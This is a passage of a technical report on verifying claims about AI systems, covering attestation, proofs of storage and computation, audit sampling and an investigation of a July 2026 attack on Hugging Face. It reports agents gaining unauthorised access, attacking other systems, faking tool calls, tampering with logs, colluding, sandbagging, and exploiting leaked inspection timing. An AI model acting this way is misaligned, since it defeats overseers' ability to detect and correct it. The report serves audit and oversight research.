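Some security specialists object that the reason for using a TEE is protection from the machine's owner. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes one of them, Moore, who calls physical access "the entire point". The article also identifies more than a dozen organisations whose public assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false. Meta told its author that WhatsApp has additional protections that would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

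Intel and AMD can reasonably exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and a cloud customer who mainly fears remote intruders still gets valuable protection. But an auditor who suspects the system's owner also needs protection against physical attacks, because the owner may carry them out. Attestable Audits was meant to withstand physical attackers, and Schnabl and colleagues assumed that memory encryption would keep them out. The later findings undermine that assumption for the Intel and AMD systems they list as alternatives to AWS's.

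How much an attestation proves therefore depends on who has physical access to the machine. A developer that rents the machine from an independent cloud company would need help from someone inside that company to tamper with the hardware. This makes an attestation much harder to forge, though the checker then has to trust the cloud company. A developer that owns its data centre needs no such help. Birkholz and colleagues noted in 2023 that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns. Before relying on an attestation from a developer's own data centre, a checker would need some physical safeguard that the developer couldn't remove without the checker's knowledge.

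## Tests and challenges set by the checker

A checker can sometimes verify a claim about a machine without a trusted chip, by setting the machine a task it can complete only if the claim is true. For example, if a cloud company claims that it still stores a customer's file, the customer can ask for randomly chosen parts of it. A correct answer is good evidence because the company needed the data to produce it and couldn't have prepared it without knowing which parts the customer would request.

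Checkers test both cars and AI models by making them do something and measuring the result. A car or a model can behave differently after the test, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Checking that a stored file still exists

Suppose an auditor wants to check that a storage company still has a firm's archived log. She could ask for a hash of the whole file, but the company could compute the hash once, delete the file and keep giving the same answer. If she sent a new nonce each time and asked for a hash of the nonce and the file together, the company would have to read the entire file for every check. She would also need her own copy to know the right answer.

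In 2007 Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues published a cheaper method, called provable data possession:

1. While she still has a copy of the log, the auditor divides it into numbered blocks. She uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block, which ties the block's contents to its number.
2. She gives the blocks and tags to the storage company, deletes her copy and keeps the key.
3. Later, she picks some block numbers at random and sends them to the company.
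4. The company combines those blocks and their tags into one short answer, which she checks with her key.

If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, each request has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a block that survives. All c requests do so with a probability of about (1 − f)^c, so her chance of catching the loss is:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)^c

| Share of blocks missing | Chance of detection with 460 requests | Requests needed for a 99% chance |
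|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% | 44 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 4,603 |

The size of the file hardly matters, so 460 requests work about as well for a million blocks as for ten thousand. The company also can't improve its odds of avoiding detection by choosing which blocks to lose, as long as it can't predict the requests.

Sampling is poor at catching small losses, and a dishonest firm may want to delete only a small part of its log. If the log has 10,000 blocks and the firm deletes the one with an incriminating entry, a checker who requests 460 blocks at random has only a 4.6% chance of requesting the missing one.

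Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski addressed this in their proofs of retrievability, also published in 2007. The owner first encodes the file with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundant data to rebuild the file after a limited loss. If the code can repair a loss of up to 10%, the company would have to lose more than 10% of the blocks to make any entry unrecoverable. A loss that large would have a 99% chance of being caught with 44 requests.

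In their main design, the owner encrypts the file and hides random check values, called sentinels, among the blocks. The company can't tell sentinels from encrypted data, so if it deletes much of the file, it will probably delete some sentinels too. The owner tests the company by asking for the values at some of the sentinels' positions. Each request reveals where those sentinels are, so the owner can use each one only once and eventually runs out.

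Either method shows that the company could retrieve the data when asked. Neither shows where the data is or how many copies exist, because the company might have fetched the blocks from another company. The checker also has to hold the secret key, because a company that made the tags itself could edit the log, compute new tags and pass every later check.

### Checking that a device is empty

A proof of secure erasure tests the opposite claim, that a device has erased everything in its writable memory, including any malicious software. This is useful for simple devices, such as sensors, that have no security chip. The owner can then install new software and know that nothing old remains.

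Suppose malicious software occupies one kilobyte of a sensor's 64 kilobytes of writable memory. The checker sends the sensor 64 kilobytes of random data and asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so the malicious software has to either overwrite itself or lose a kilobyte of the data and guess the missing 8,192 bits, which it has almost no chance of getting right.

This sends twice as much data over the connection as the device's memory can hold. The checker can halve the traffic by asking for a hash of the data instead, but the hash must include a random value that she reveals only after sending all the data. Otherwise, the device could update the hash as the data arrived and discard each piece.

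In another variant, the checker sends a short description of a problem, instead of the data, and the device can't solve the problem without using all its memory. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs designed such a problem in 2011, but the time to solve it grows with the square of the memory, so a device with ten times the memory needs about a hundred times as long. Karvelas and Kiayias (2014) claim a design whose time grows only slightly faster than the memory.

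These proofs depend on two assumptions that are reasonable for a sensor on a workbench but much harder to justify for a server in a data centre. The checker must know the true size of the memory from a source she trusts, or the device could keep the malicious software in memory she doesn't know about. The device must also be unable to communicate with anyone else during the test, because a helper could store the data for it. Even a perfect proof covers only that device, so if a company claimed to have deleted a customer's records, an empty server wouldn't show that no copy existed elsewhere.

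### Volkswagen's emissions tests

A storage company needs the data to pass a random challenge, whatever it intends to do afterwards, but a car can pass an emissions test and then pollute more on the road. Regulators used to measure cars mainly in laboratories, where a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software exploited the differences between this test and ordinary driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it recognised the test from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running.

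In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over several routes, including motorways, city streets and hills. They measured nitrogen oxides, pollutants that damage the lungs. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat had both met the US limit in a laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit.

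Volkswagen had designed its cars to pass the laboratory test regardless of how much they emitted on the road, so the readings, though unaltered, were almost no evidence of road emissions.

The road measurements didn't show why the cars polluted more. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and found they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing an illegal "defeat device" and said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

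*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses Volkswagen as an example of a problem AI testers should expect. An AI system might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The argument applies to any system that behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, whether or not it is conscious or has real desires. Volkswagen's cars behaved this way without understanding anything.

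### What queries from outside can establish

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that no black-box audit can tell two systems apart if one can reproduce the other's behaviour exactly. If the imitation is imperfect, the auditor can expose it only with an input on which the two systems' outputs differ in a way she can perceive.

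The imitation only has to match in the ways the evaluator checks. If she marks each answer right or wrong and ignores its wording, a model could hide messages in the wording without affecting her results. Harder questions may draw out more of a model's ability, but they don't help her tell apart two outputs that look the same to her. The two-histories argument about agents' logs is similar, except that here the evaluator collects the evidence herself, which doesn't help if an honest system and a dishonest one would give her the same answers.

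An online platform can deceive an auditor more easily than a car can, because it can often tell who is making a request from the account, the network address and the pattern of requests. Suppose a job site illegally hides some senior jobs from women, and an auditor submits 200 pairs of profiles that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the site treats 5% of such pairs differently, the auditor has a chance of over 99.99% of seeing at least one case, by the formula for missing blocks.

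If the site recognised 98% of the auditor's pairs and showed equal results for them, only 0.1% of her pairs would reveal the discrimination, and her chance of seeing a case would fall to 18%. This assumes the site recognises each pair independently. If she sent all the pairs from one network address and the site recognised that address, it could show equal results for every pair, however many she sent.

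An auditor can respond as the West Virginia researchers did, by measuring ordinary use. For example, she could ask real users to share what the site showed them, then compare that with what it showed her test profiles. A difference would be a reason to distrust the test. But the site must not know who is sharing, or it could give those users better treatment too.

A discriminatory result is much stronger evidence than a clean one. If the site hides a job from one of the auditor's profiles because the profile is female, the claim that it never does so is false, whether or not it recognised the profile as the auditor's. Clean results support a claim about other users only if the site couldn't tell the auditor's profiles from theirs.

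### Tests that look like real tasks

A checker can also try to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse this strategy for an AI system whose aims may conflict with its user's. If the system can't tell whether a task is real, it may misbehave in a test and reveal its aims, or behave well on a real task in case it is a test.

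Mixing tests with real tasks can deter an agent from misbehaving. Suppose an agent will face nine tests and one real task in random order. It gains G by misbehaving on the real task and loses L by misbehaving in a test. Each task has a 1 in 10 chance of being real, so misbehaving is worthwhile only if G/10 is more than 9L/10. G must therefore be more than 9L, and each extra test raises that threshold by L.

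The calculation fails if the agent can spot the tests, and realistic tests are hard to make. The checker could reuse real past tasks, but a test email mustn't reach a customer, and a capable agent might notice that nobody replies. Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models can often detect when they are being evaluated.

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from preparing its model for them, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies. Attested hardware kept the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI, so Google couldn't have trained Gemini on those questions. But Gemini still had to process each question, so it might have detected that it was being tested. AVERI gave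 Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so outsiders can't judge the results.

### Keeping the selection secret

A firm can avoid artificial tests by inspecting a random sample of an agent's real tasks. If it inspects 20% of tasks and finds violations in 4% of those, it would normally estimate that about 4% of all tasks involve violations. This works even for a hostile agent, provided the agent can't learn which tasks the firm will inspect before acting on them.

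Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, prove that the estimate is unbiased against agents that adapt their behaviour if, and only if, the selection stays secret in this way. Let ε be the share of tasks inspected, μ₁ the violation rate on inspected tasks and μ₀ the rate on the rest. The estimate is too low by:

(1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁)

Suppose the firm inspects 20% of tasks, and the agent sometimes notices an inspection and holds back. It breaks the rules in 4% of inspected tasks and 10% of the others. The true violation rate is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.8%, but the firm estimates 4% from the tasks it inspected. Zhu and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which an artificial agent knew exactly which tasks the firm would inspect. The agent attempted violations in 79.2% of tasks, while the estimated rate was zero.

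Agents could learn about an inspection from an obvious notice or just from a delay. In a monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, each inspection held up the agent's action while it re-examined everything the agent had read, and the timestamps on the agent's tools revealed the delay. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), an observer's ability to tell inspected tasks from others was at most 0.044 when the agent had read little but at least 0.91 when it had read a lot. An agent could therefore make inspections easier to spot by reading more files first.

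They also ran 4,000 tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model. A malicious email told the model to forward confidential data unless it saw an audit notice. When inspections came with a notice, the firm's statistical method put the violation rate at no more than 19.0%, although the actual rate was 20.5%. When the same inspections came without one, the upper limit stayed above the actual rate throughout. They chose part of this analysis after the run. The model was also following an instruction that named the notice, and vaguer instructions had no effect. The experiment shows that a leak can invalidate the estimate, but it doesn't show that models look for leaks on their own.

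Inspecting more tasks reduces the bias but doesn't solve the problem, because it also narrows the margin of error around the wrong estimate. Zhu and colleagues show that raising the inspection rate, up to at least one third, makes the stated upper limit wrong after fewer tasks.

The simplest remedy is to wait until the agent has acted before choosing which tasks to inspect. The agent then can't react to the choice, but the firm can't stop a harmful action this way. If the firm needs to inspect a task beforehand, the inspection must not change anything the agent can see, including how long its tools take.

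### When more inspection leads to more concealment

Even if the checker selects cases in secret, an agent has a reason to hide its violations. The economics working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models this problem. It starts from the standard economic theory of enforcement, in which people break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Inspections can therefore be rare if the penalty is large enough. If breaking a rule gains 10 and the penalty is 1,001, inspecting 1% of cases is just enough to deter the violation, provided every inspection would find it.

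Gans and Holden find that stronger auditing deters some violations but makes the remaining ones better hidden. In an example with invented numbers, an agent that breaks a rule faces a penalty of 100 if an inspector finds out. Spending 2 on hiding the violation cuts the chance that an inspection finds it from 100% to 20%.

| | Firm inspects 2% of tasks | Firm inspects 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty without hiding | 2 | 10 |
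| Cost of hiding plus expected penalty | 2.4 | 4 |
| What violators do | Act openly | Hide the violation |
| Which agents break the rule | Those that gain more than 2 | Those that gain more than 4 |
| Chance of catching a given violation | 2% | 2% |

Inspecting five times as often deters the agents that would have gained between 2 and 4. But the remaining violators start hiding, so the firm is no more likely to catch any one of them. A manager who looked only at the results of each inspection would see far fewer violations and might conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

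The firm could instead raise the penalty to 10,000 and keep inspecting 2% of tasks. The agent would then lose 42 on average by hiding a violation, because a fifth of inspections would still find it. Penalties for people are limited by what they can pay and by their freedom to quit. A company that trains an AI agent writes the agent's objective, so it can set the penalty much higher. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can then deter every type of agent in their model, provided that evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which tasks will be inspected.

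If the agent can erase all the evidence for 2, no penalty will deter a violation. The violation costs the agent 2 whether the penalty is 100 or a million, because nobody will impose the penalty. The firm has to make erasure more expensive or reduce the gain from breaking the rule.

A firm can reduce what an agent gains by breaking the rules if it gives credit for stopping. Market Business News reports that Gans and Holden analyse a task that no agent can complete by permitted means. Suppose completing the task earns 10 and stopping earns nothing. Breaking the rules then gains 10, which makes it well worth erasing the evidence. If an agent gets 9 for correctly reporting that it can't continue, breaking the rules gains only 1 more and is no longer worthwhile. But generous credit could also encourage agents to give up on difficult tasks they could have finished honestly, so the firm needs a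 way to tell which tasks were impossible.

Work on a related problem suggests that the firm should also consider how many flagged actions its staff can review. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find that a partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence when people have to review what the AI flags. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are violations, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 5% of the harmless actions, for a total of 585 flags. If staff can review only 200, chosen at random, they will find about 31 violations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% leaves 189 flags, so the same staff can review them all and find all 90 flagged violations.

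### The Hugging Face attack

Gans and Holden apply their model to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit particular weaknesses and submit secret strings, called flags, as proof. Many agents had already obtained the flags by unauthorised means. The benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on how they had got the flags, though OpenAI's grader didn't perform one. They therefore attacked other systems and looked for ways to defeat the check they expected.

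The prospect of an audit changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was an effort to conceal. Ozer and Nti, citing the investigation of the attack, report that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. Some agents tried to modify the local logs, even though OpenAI kept its main record elsewhere.

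The same tampering could have defeated a real check on how the agents got their answers if OpenAI had left the check's evidence within their reach. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), the more credible such a check is, the stronger the agents' incentive to tamper with the evidence. The paper suggests making agents expect detection in other ways, for example with honeytokens, which are false pieces of data that alert defenders when someone uses them. However, its model treats the agents' perceived risk of detection as a known constant, and a real defender would have to estimate it.

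The attack matches two predictions of Gans and Holden's economic model. The agents had something to gain from defeating a check, and they looked for ways to alter the evidence. But one incident can't confirm the model, especially since Gans and Holden wrote it after the incident.

### Penalties and prevention

Gans and Holden's case for rare audits depends on the agent responding to the penalties in its objective. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training reliably produces obedience. During training, the developer can reward or penalise only the behaviour it notices. In those cases, an agent that always follows a rule behaves identically to one that follows it only when it expects someone to notice, so the developer can't tell from the training record which one it has produced.

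The paper also objects that an agent with enough to gain could accept the penalty, even if the developer always imposed it. Gans and Holden can reply that the developer could increase the penalty, but the developer would still have to know that the agent had learned to avoid the penalty itself and not just the situations in which it had been penalised.

Experiments with current models give some support to using clear instructions rather than threats. Ozer and Nti found that a threat of review deterred one model from cheating, while a clearly stated rule worked in all of them. About a third of the agents that cheated had considered in their reasoning whether they would be caught. In 33% of the cheating solutions, the code disguised a special case as a general rule, so a reviewer who only read the code could have missed the cheat.

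For the most important rules, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* recommends a guard that blocks a violation before it happens. For example, the mail gateway could refuse any email without a matching grant. The agent then couldn't have sent tx-23, however much it stood to gain. This works because a program can compare an email with a grant quickly and reliably. The gateway couldn't enforce a rule against misleading customers this way, because deciding whether an email is misleading takes judgment. A firm would still need to inspect a sample of emails to customers and make sure the agent couldn't control the selection or the evidence. Guards also slow agents down, and the paper warns that companies under competitive pressure tend to drop such measures first.

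## Proofs of computation that an untrusted party can produce

Nearly every artifact so far depends on keeping something out of the audited party's control, such as a signing key, a second record or the choice of which tasks to inspect. A proof of computation needs no such safeguard, so the audited party can run the program and write the proof on its own machines. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a valid proof of a false statement, so the proof, like the factors of 8,051, is good evidence even if the party supplying it is dishonest.

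Researchers call this field verifiable computation. It grew out of a practical problem, in which a customer gives a heavy calculation to someone with a bigger computer and wants to check the answer without repeating the work. The usual arrangement has four steps:

1. The prover (here, the audited party) and the checker agree on a program F. The prover publishes a commitment to its own data w, such as a model's weights. A commitment is a short value, like a Merkle root, that fixes the data so the prover can't change them later.
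2. The checker supplies an input x.
3. The prover computes the output y = F(w, x) and returns it with a proof.
4. The checker runs a verification program on the commitment, the input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

A proof system needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover's proof always passes. Soundness means that if the output is wrong, no prover with feasible computing power can make the checker accept it, except with a tiny probability. *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, uses a stronger version called knowledge soundness, which requires that a prover whose proof passes know data that fit the statement. If the proof also reveals nothing about the data beyond the truth of the statement, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

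### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Checking an answer can take much less work than computing it. Suppose a firm multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and claims that the product is C. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. A method named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds lets a checker test the claim in about 3n². The checker picks a vector r of random zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares the two results. If C is correct, the results always match.

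Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the firm claims that the last number is 51. The checker has four possible vectors to choose from:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Mismatch |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Mismatch |

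Two of the four choices of r expose the error. In general, a wrong C passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. Suppose an entry in column j is wrong and every number in r except the j-th is fixed. Setting the j-th number to 0 or to 1 gives different errors in that entry's row, so at most one choice can hide the mistake. Twenty independent trials cut the risk of accepting a wrong C to less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, those trials take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the product itself.

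The checker must choose r after the firm has committed to C. If the firm knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. Most practical proofs have no live checker, so the prover derives each random challenge by hashing everything it has written so far. It can't choose the hash output directly, but it can change its message and try again, so an error probability of one in a million would be far too large. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models with an error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt. Even after 2⁶⁰ attempts, a cheating prover would have at most about a one in nine trillion chance of success.

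### From a matrix product to a language model

Freivalds' check requires the checker to have both matrices. In a language model, one of them contains the weights, which may be secret and number in the billions. The sumcheck protocol avoids this requirement by reducing a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one value.

Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1:

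1. The prover adds up the two values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 5x + 3. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. She picks a random number for x, say 4, which makes the expression 23. The prover sends g(4, y), which is 7y + 8. Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 15, which add up to 23.
3. She picks a random y, say 5, which gives 43. She then works out g(4, 5) herself and also gets 43.

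A prover who claimed 12 would have to start with a different expression, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so unless the checker happened to pick that point, the prover would have another false claim to defend in step 2, and the checker would eventually catch it with her own calculation. In real systems she picks from so many numbers that she almost never picks the meeting point. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

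*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how these parts fit together for a neural network. The prover can use sumcheck for the model's matrix multiplications because every entry of a matrix product is a sum. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, it proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table. At the end, the checker needs some values from the committed weights, which the prover supplies with a short proof that they match the commitment.

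A design mistake can still cause the verifier to accept a false proof. These systems calculate modulo a prime number, so large values wrap around. Modulo 31, for instance, 20 + 20 equals 9, and a prover could pass off 9 as the true sum. Solberg therefore bounds every intermediate value so that none can wrap, and tests the verifier by corrupting each message of a proof in turn. Such tests can't find every bug, so a checker should get the verification program from someone other than the audited party and prefer one that many people have examined.

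### The cost of proving a model's output

Proving is much slower than computing because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. Sable's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers for 16,384 tokens and a model of 32 billion parameters. The table gives Solberg's figures for three systems, each running on one GPU. These figures exclude the one-time work of committing to the weights.

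| System | Year | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| Sable | 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Sable ran on a newer GPU than zkLLM and, unlike the other two, doesn't hide the weights. FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, proves a model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, and by default each proof checks a single output token. Solberg designed a competing system, but the code for Sable is public, so others can repeat its measurements.

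Generating a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model in Solberg's own software. For the 4,096-token case, it takes about 90 times as long as running a fast standard version. That proof costs 6.4 cents to generate at public rental prices, takes up 135 megabytes, and can be checked in 19 seconds on one processor core.

Older estimates of the computation required are far higher. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, plus 23 days for commitments. That calculation assumes a separate proof and a new commitment for every token, but a provider needs to commit to its weights only once, and newer systems prove a whole reply in one pass. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) judged that these proofs still needed research because they worked only for small models and required orders of magnitude too much computation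 for the largest ones. The results from Sable and FlashProve show that the proofs are no longer limited to small models. Proving every reply would still take too much computation for a company that had to do it.

Published speeds also depend heavily on the set-up. Xia and colleagues list a peak of 174 tokens a minute for DeepProve, another proof system, on the small model GPT-2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest version of GPT-2, or about 9 tokens a minute.

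### When rerunning the model is cheaper

A checker who has the weights may not need a proof. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports a proof for one block of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that took 41 seconds to make and 0.18 seconds to verify. Simply repeating the calculation took 0.09 seconds. Sable has a similar limitation, since Solberg recommends it only for models with public weights. Its proofs leak a little of the weights each time, and about 19,000 of them would reveal everything. But if the weights are public, a checker with the same GPU could rerun the 4,096-token case in about two seconds. Proofs are most useful for secret weights, which require a zero-knowledge system, or for checkers without the hardware to run the model. (Trusted execution environments are a cheaper way to protect secret weights, but require trust in the hardware.)

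Rounding can also make a rerun of a model produce a different output from the original run, even when both runs are honest. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different GPUs, and even different batch sizes on one GPU, add numbers in different orders. A tiny difference can change which word the model outputs, and every later word may then differ too.

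One solution, Sable, removes the rounding differences by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and a fixed rule for every rounding step. Anyone who runs this version gets identical output, but the provider has to serve it to customers in place of the original. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next word as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

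The checker can instead accept small differences. Under *TOPLOC*, the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the weights recomputes those values and accepts a near match. In experiments, the method caught every change to the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms across several types of GPU. This is good evidence that it detects the substitutions tested, but weaker evidence that it would catch a provider who knows the tolerance and looks for a cheaper model that stays within it.

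A checker can also recompute only part of the work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those along a path through the network for the client to check. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. But as with the storage checks, checking a sample is a poor way to catch a change to only a few values.

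If two providers run the same program and disagree, a referee can settle the dispute by repeating a single step. Each provider commits to the program's state after every step. The referee compares the two states at the halfway point, picks the half in which they first diverge, and repeats until one step remains. A program of a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. Xia and colleagues note that only one of the providers has to be honest. The providers' machines must also produce exactly the same numbers, or the referee will be judging a rounding difference.

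### Proof-of-learning

In 2021 Jia and colleagues applied partial re-execution to training. Their scheme, called proof-of-learning, is meant to let a developer show that it trained a model, for example in a dispute with someone who stole a copy. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records the data it used between them. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and accepts if her result is close enough to the saved one, allowing for differences caused by rounding.

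Proof-of-learning relied on the assumption that making a convincing training record for a stolen model would take at least as much work as training one. Jia and colleagues supported this with experiments, but other researchers later found a counterexample. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) identified further weaknesses. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works, because the assumptions it would need lead to unsolved problems in learning theory.

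The assumption failed because the check tests only whether neighbouring checkpoints are consistent. A true training run passes, but other sequences of checkpoints can pass too, whereas two matrices have only one product. Nothing guarantees that those other sequences take much computation to produce. The experiments could show that particular forgeries took a lot of computation, but they couldn't rule out untried ones that took less. Proofs of computation also depend on unproven assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash, but these are much narrower, and cryptographers have spent decades trying to break them.

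### Claims about training data

Forged training records also undermine claims about which data a model was trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if two records with different data end in the same model, the model appears both to have and not to have trained on certain examples. A developer accused of using a pirated book could then produce a record that omits the book.

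A full proof of training closes much of this gap because it allows no tolerance between steps. The developer commits to a dataset and proves that the agreed training program turns it into the committed model. Knowledge soundness establishes only that the developer knows a dataset that yields the model, and another might exist. The developer should therefore commit to the data before training starts, with an outside timestamp, so that it can't construct a dataset to fit the finished model.

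Such proofs still take too long to produce for large training runs. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though low-rank fine-tuning needs relatively little computation because it trains only a small addition to an existing model. At 249 seconds per step, a run of 10,000 steps that normally takes 40 minutes would take nearly a month to prove.

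Some audits require less computation because they prove a narrower claim. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests whether a committed model reaches a claimed performance level on inputs the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input, proving the operations it covers took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the model had been trained. The result shows how well the finished model performs, but not which data it was trained on.

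*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes ZKAudit, which proves facts about a dataset, including the results of checks for copyrighted material, without revealing the data. It has worked on an image classifier and a recommendation model, both far smaller than current language models. The proof covers only the test the auditor specified. If that test searches for exact copies of a book, a dataset full of close paraphrases will pass.

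### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that an output follows from its inputs, but the inputs may be false. Suppose the firm from the email case commits to its agent's March log and proves that a search of the log found no email without a grant. The proof is valid even if the agent sent a third email and never logged it, because the log would be the same. If the search ran on the mail gateway's log instead, with the gateway's signature as part of the input, the proof would be much stronger evidence. It would also let the firm keep the rest of its email private.

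A proof also covers only one computation, not whatever else the prover ran. A developer can prove one training run without disclosing ten others. It can prove that an approved model wrote the instruction "send the email", but the proof doesn't show whether the harness carried it out. FlashProve would accept a reply that the provider had cut short, because the shorter reply is also a correct output. Sable prevents this by including the stopping rule in the statement it proves. It also derives the random choices in sampled replies from a number the customer supplies. But a provider could refuse to answer until the customer sent a number that led to a reply the provider wanted, so Solberg suggests counting refusals.

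The checker also needs to know which model the commitment represents. *NanoZK* (2026) has an explicit step in which the verifier compares the commitment with the announced model's identity. Solberg warns that the commitment used to check a server must never come from that server. Anyone can recompute the commitment if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the checker can at least require it to match the one in the published results of a safety test, much as Attestable Audits compares hashes.

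As with attestation, a provider could give proofs to customers who check and serve everyone else with a smaller model. A customer can guard against this by demanding proofs for a random selection of her replies after she has received them all. If the provider used the smaller model for 10% of the replies, 44 proofs would give her a 99% chance of catching it, by the same formula as for missing blocks. At Sable's price for 4,096 tokens, those proofs would cost about $2.80. The provider can't produce a valid proof for a reply the committed model didn't give, so she should treat an unexplained refusal as a failure.

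## Inspection on the audited party's premises

An auditor who visits a company can investigate matters that no proof of computation covers, such as why an AI agent broke a rule and whether anyone noticed. She can read files the company won't publish, question its staff and ask for more information when something seems inconsistent. But she usually arrives after the system has run and reads what the company recorded, while a trusted layer observes the system as it runs. How much her visit adds depends on who selects those records and what she can compare them with.

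*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such a visit. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety. The three studied the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

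### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and requested one of the questions. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had planned for two days on site and later invited them back twice. The evidence grew with each visit:

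| Visit | Agent transcripts | Entries from the message board |
|---|---|---|
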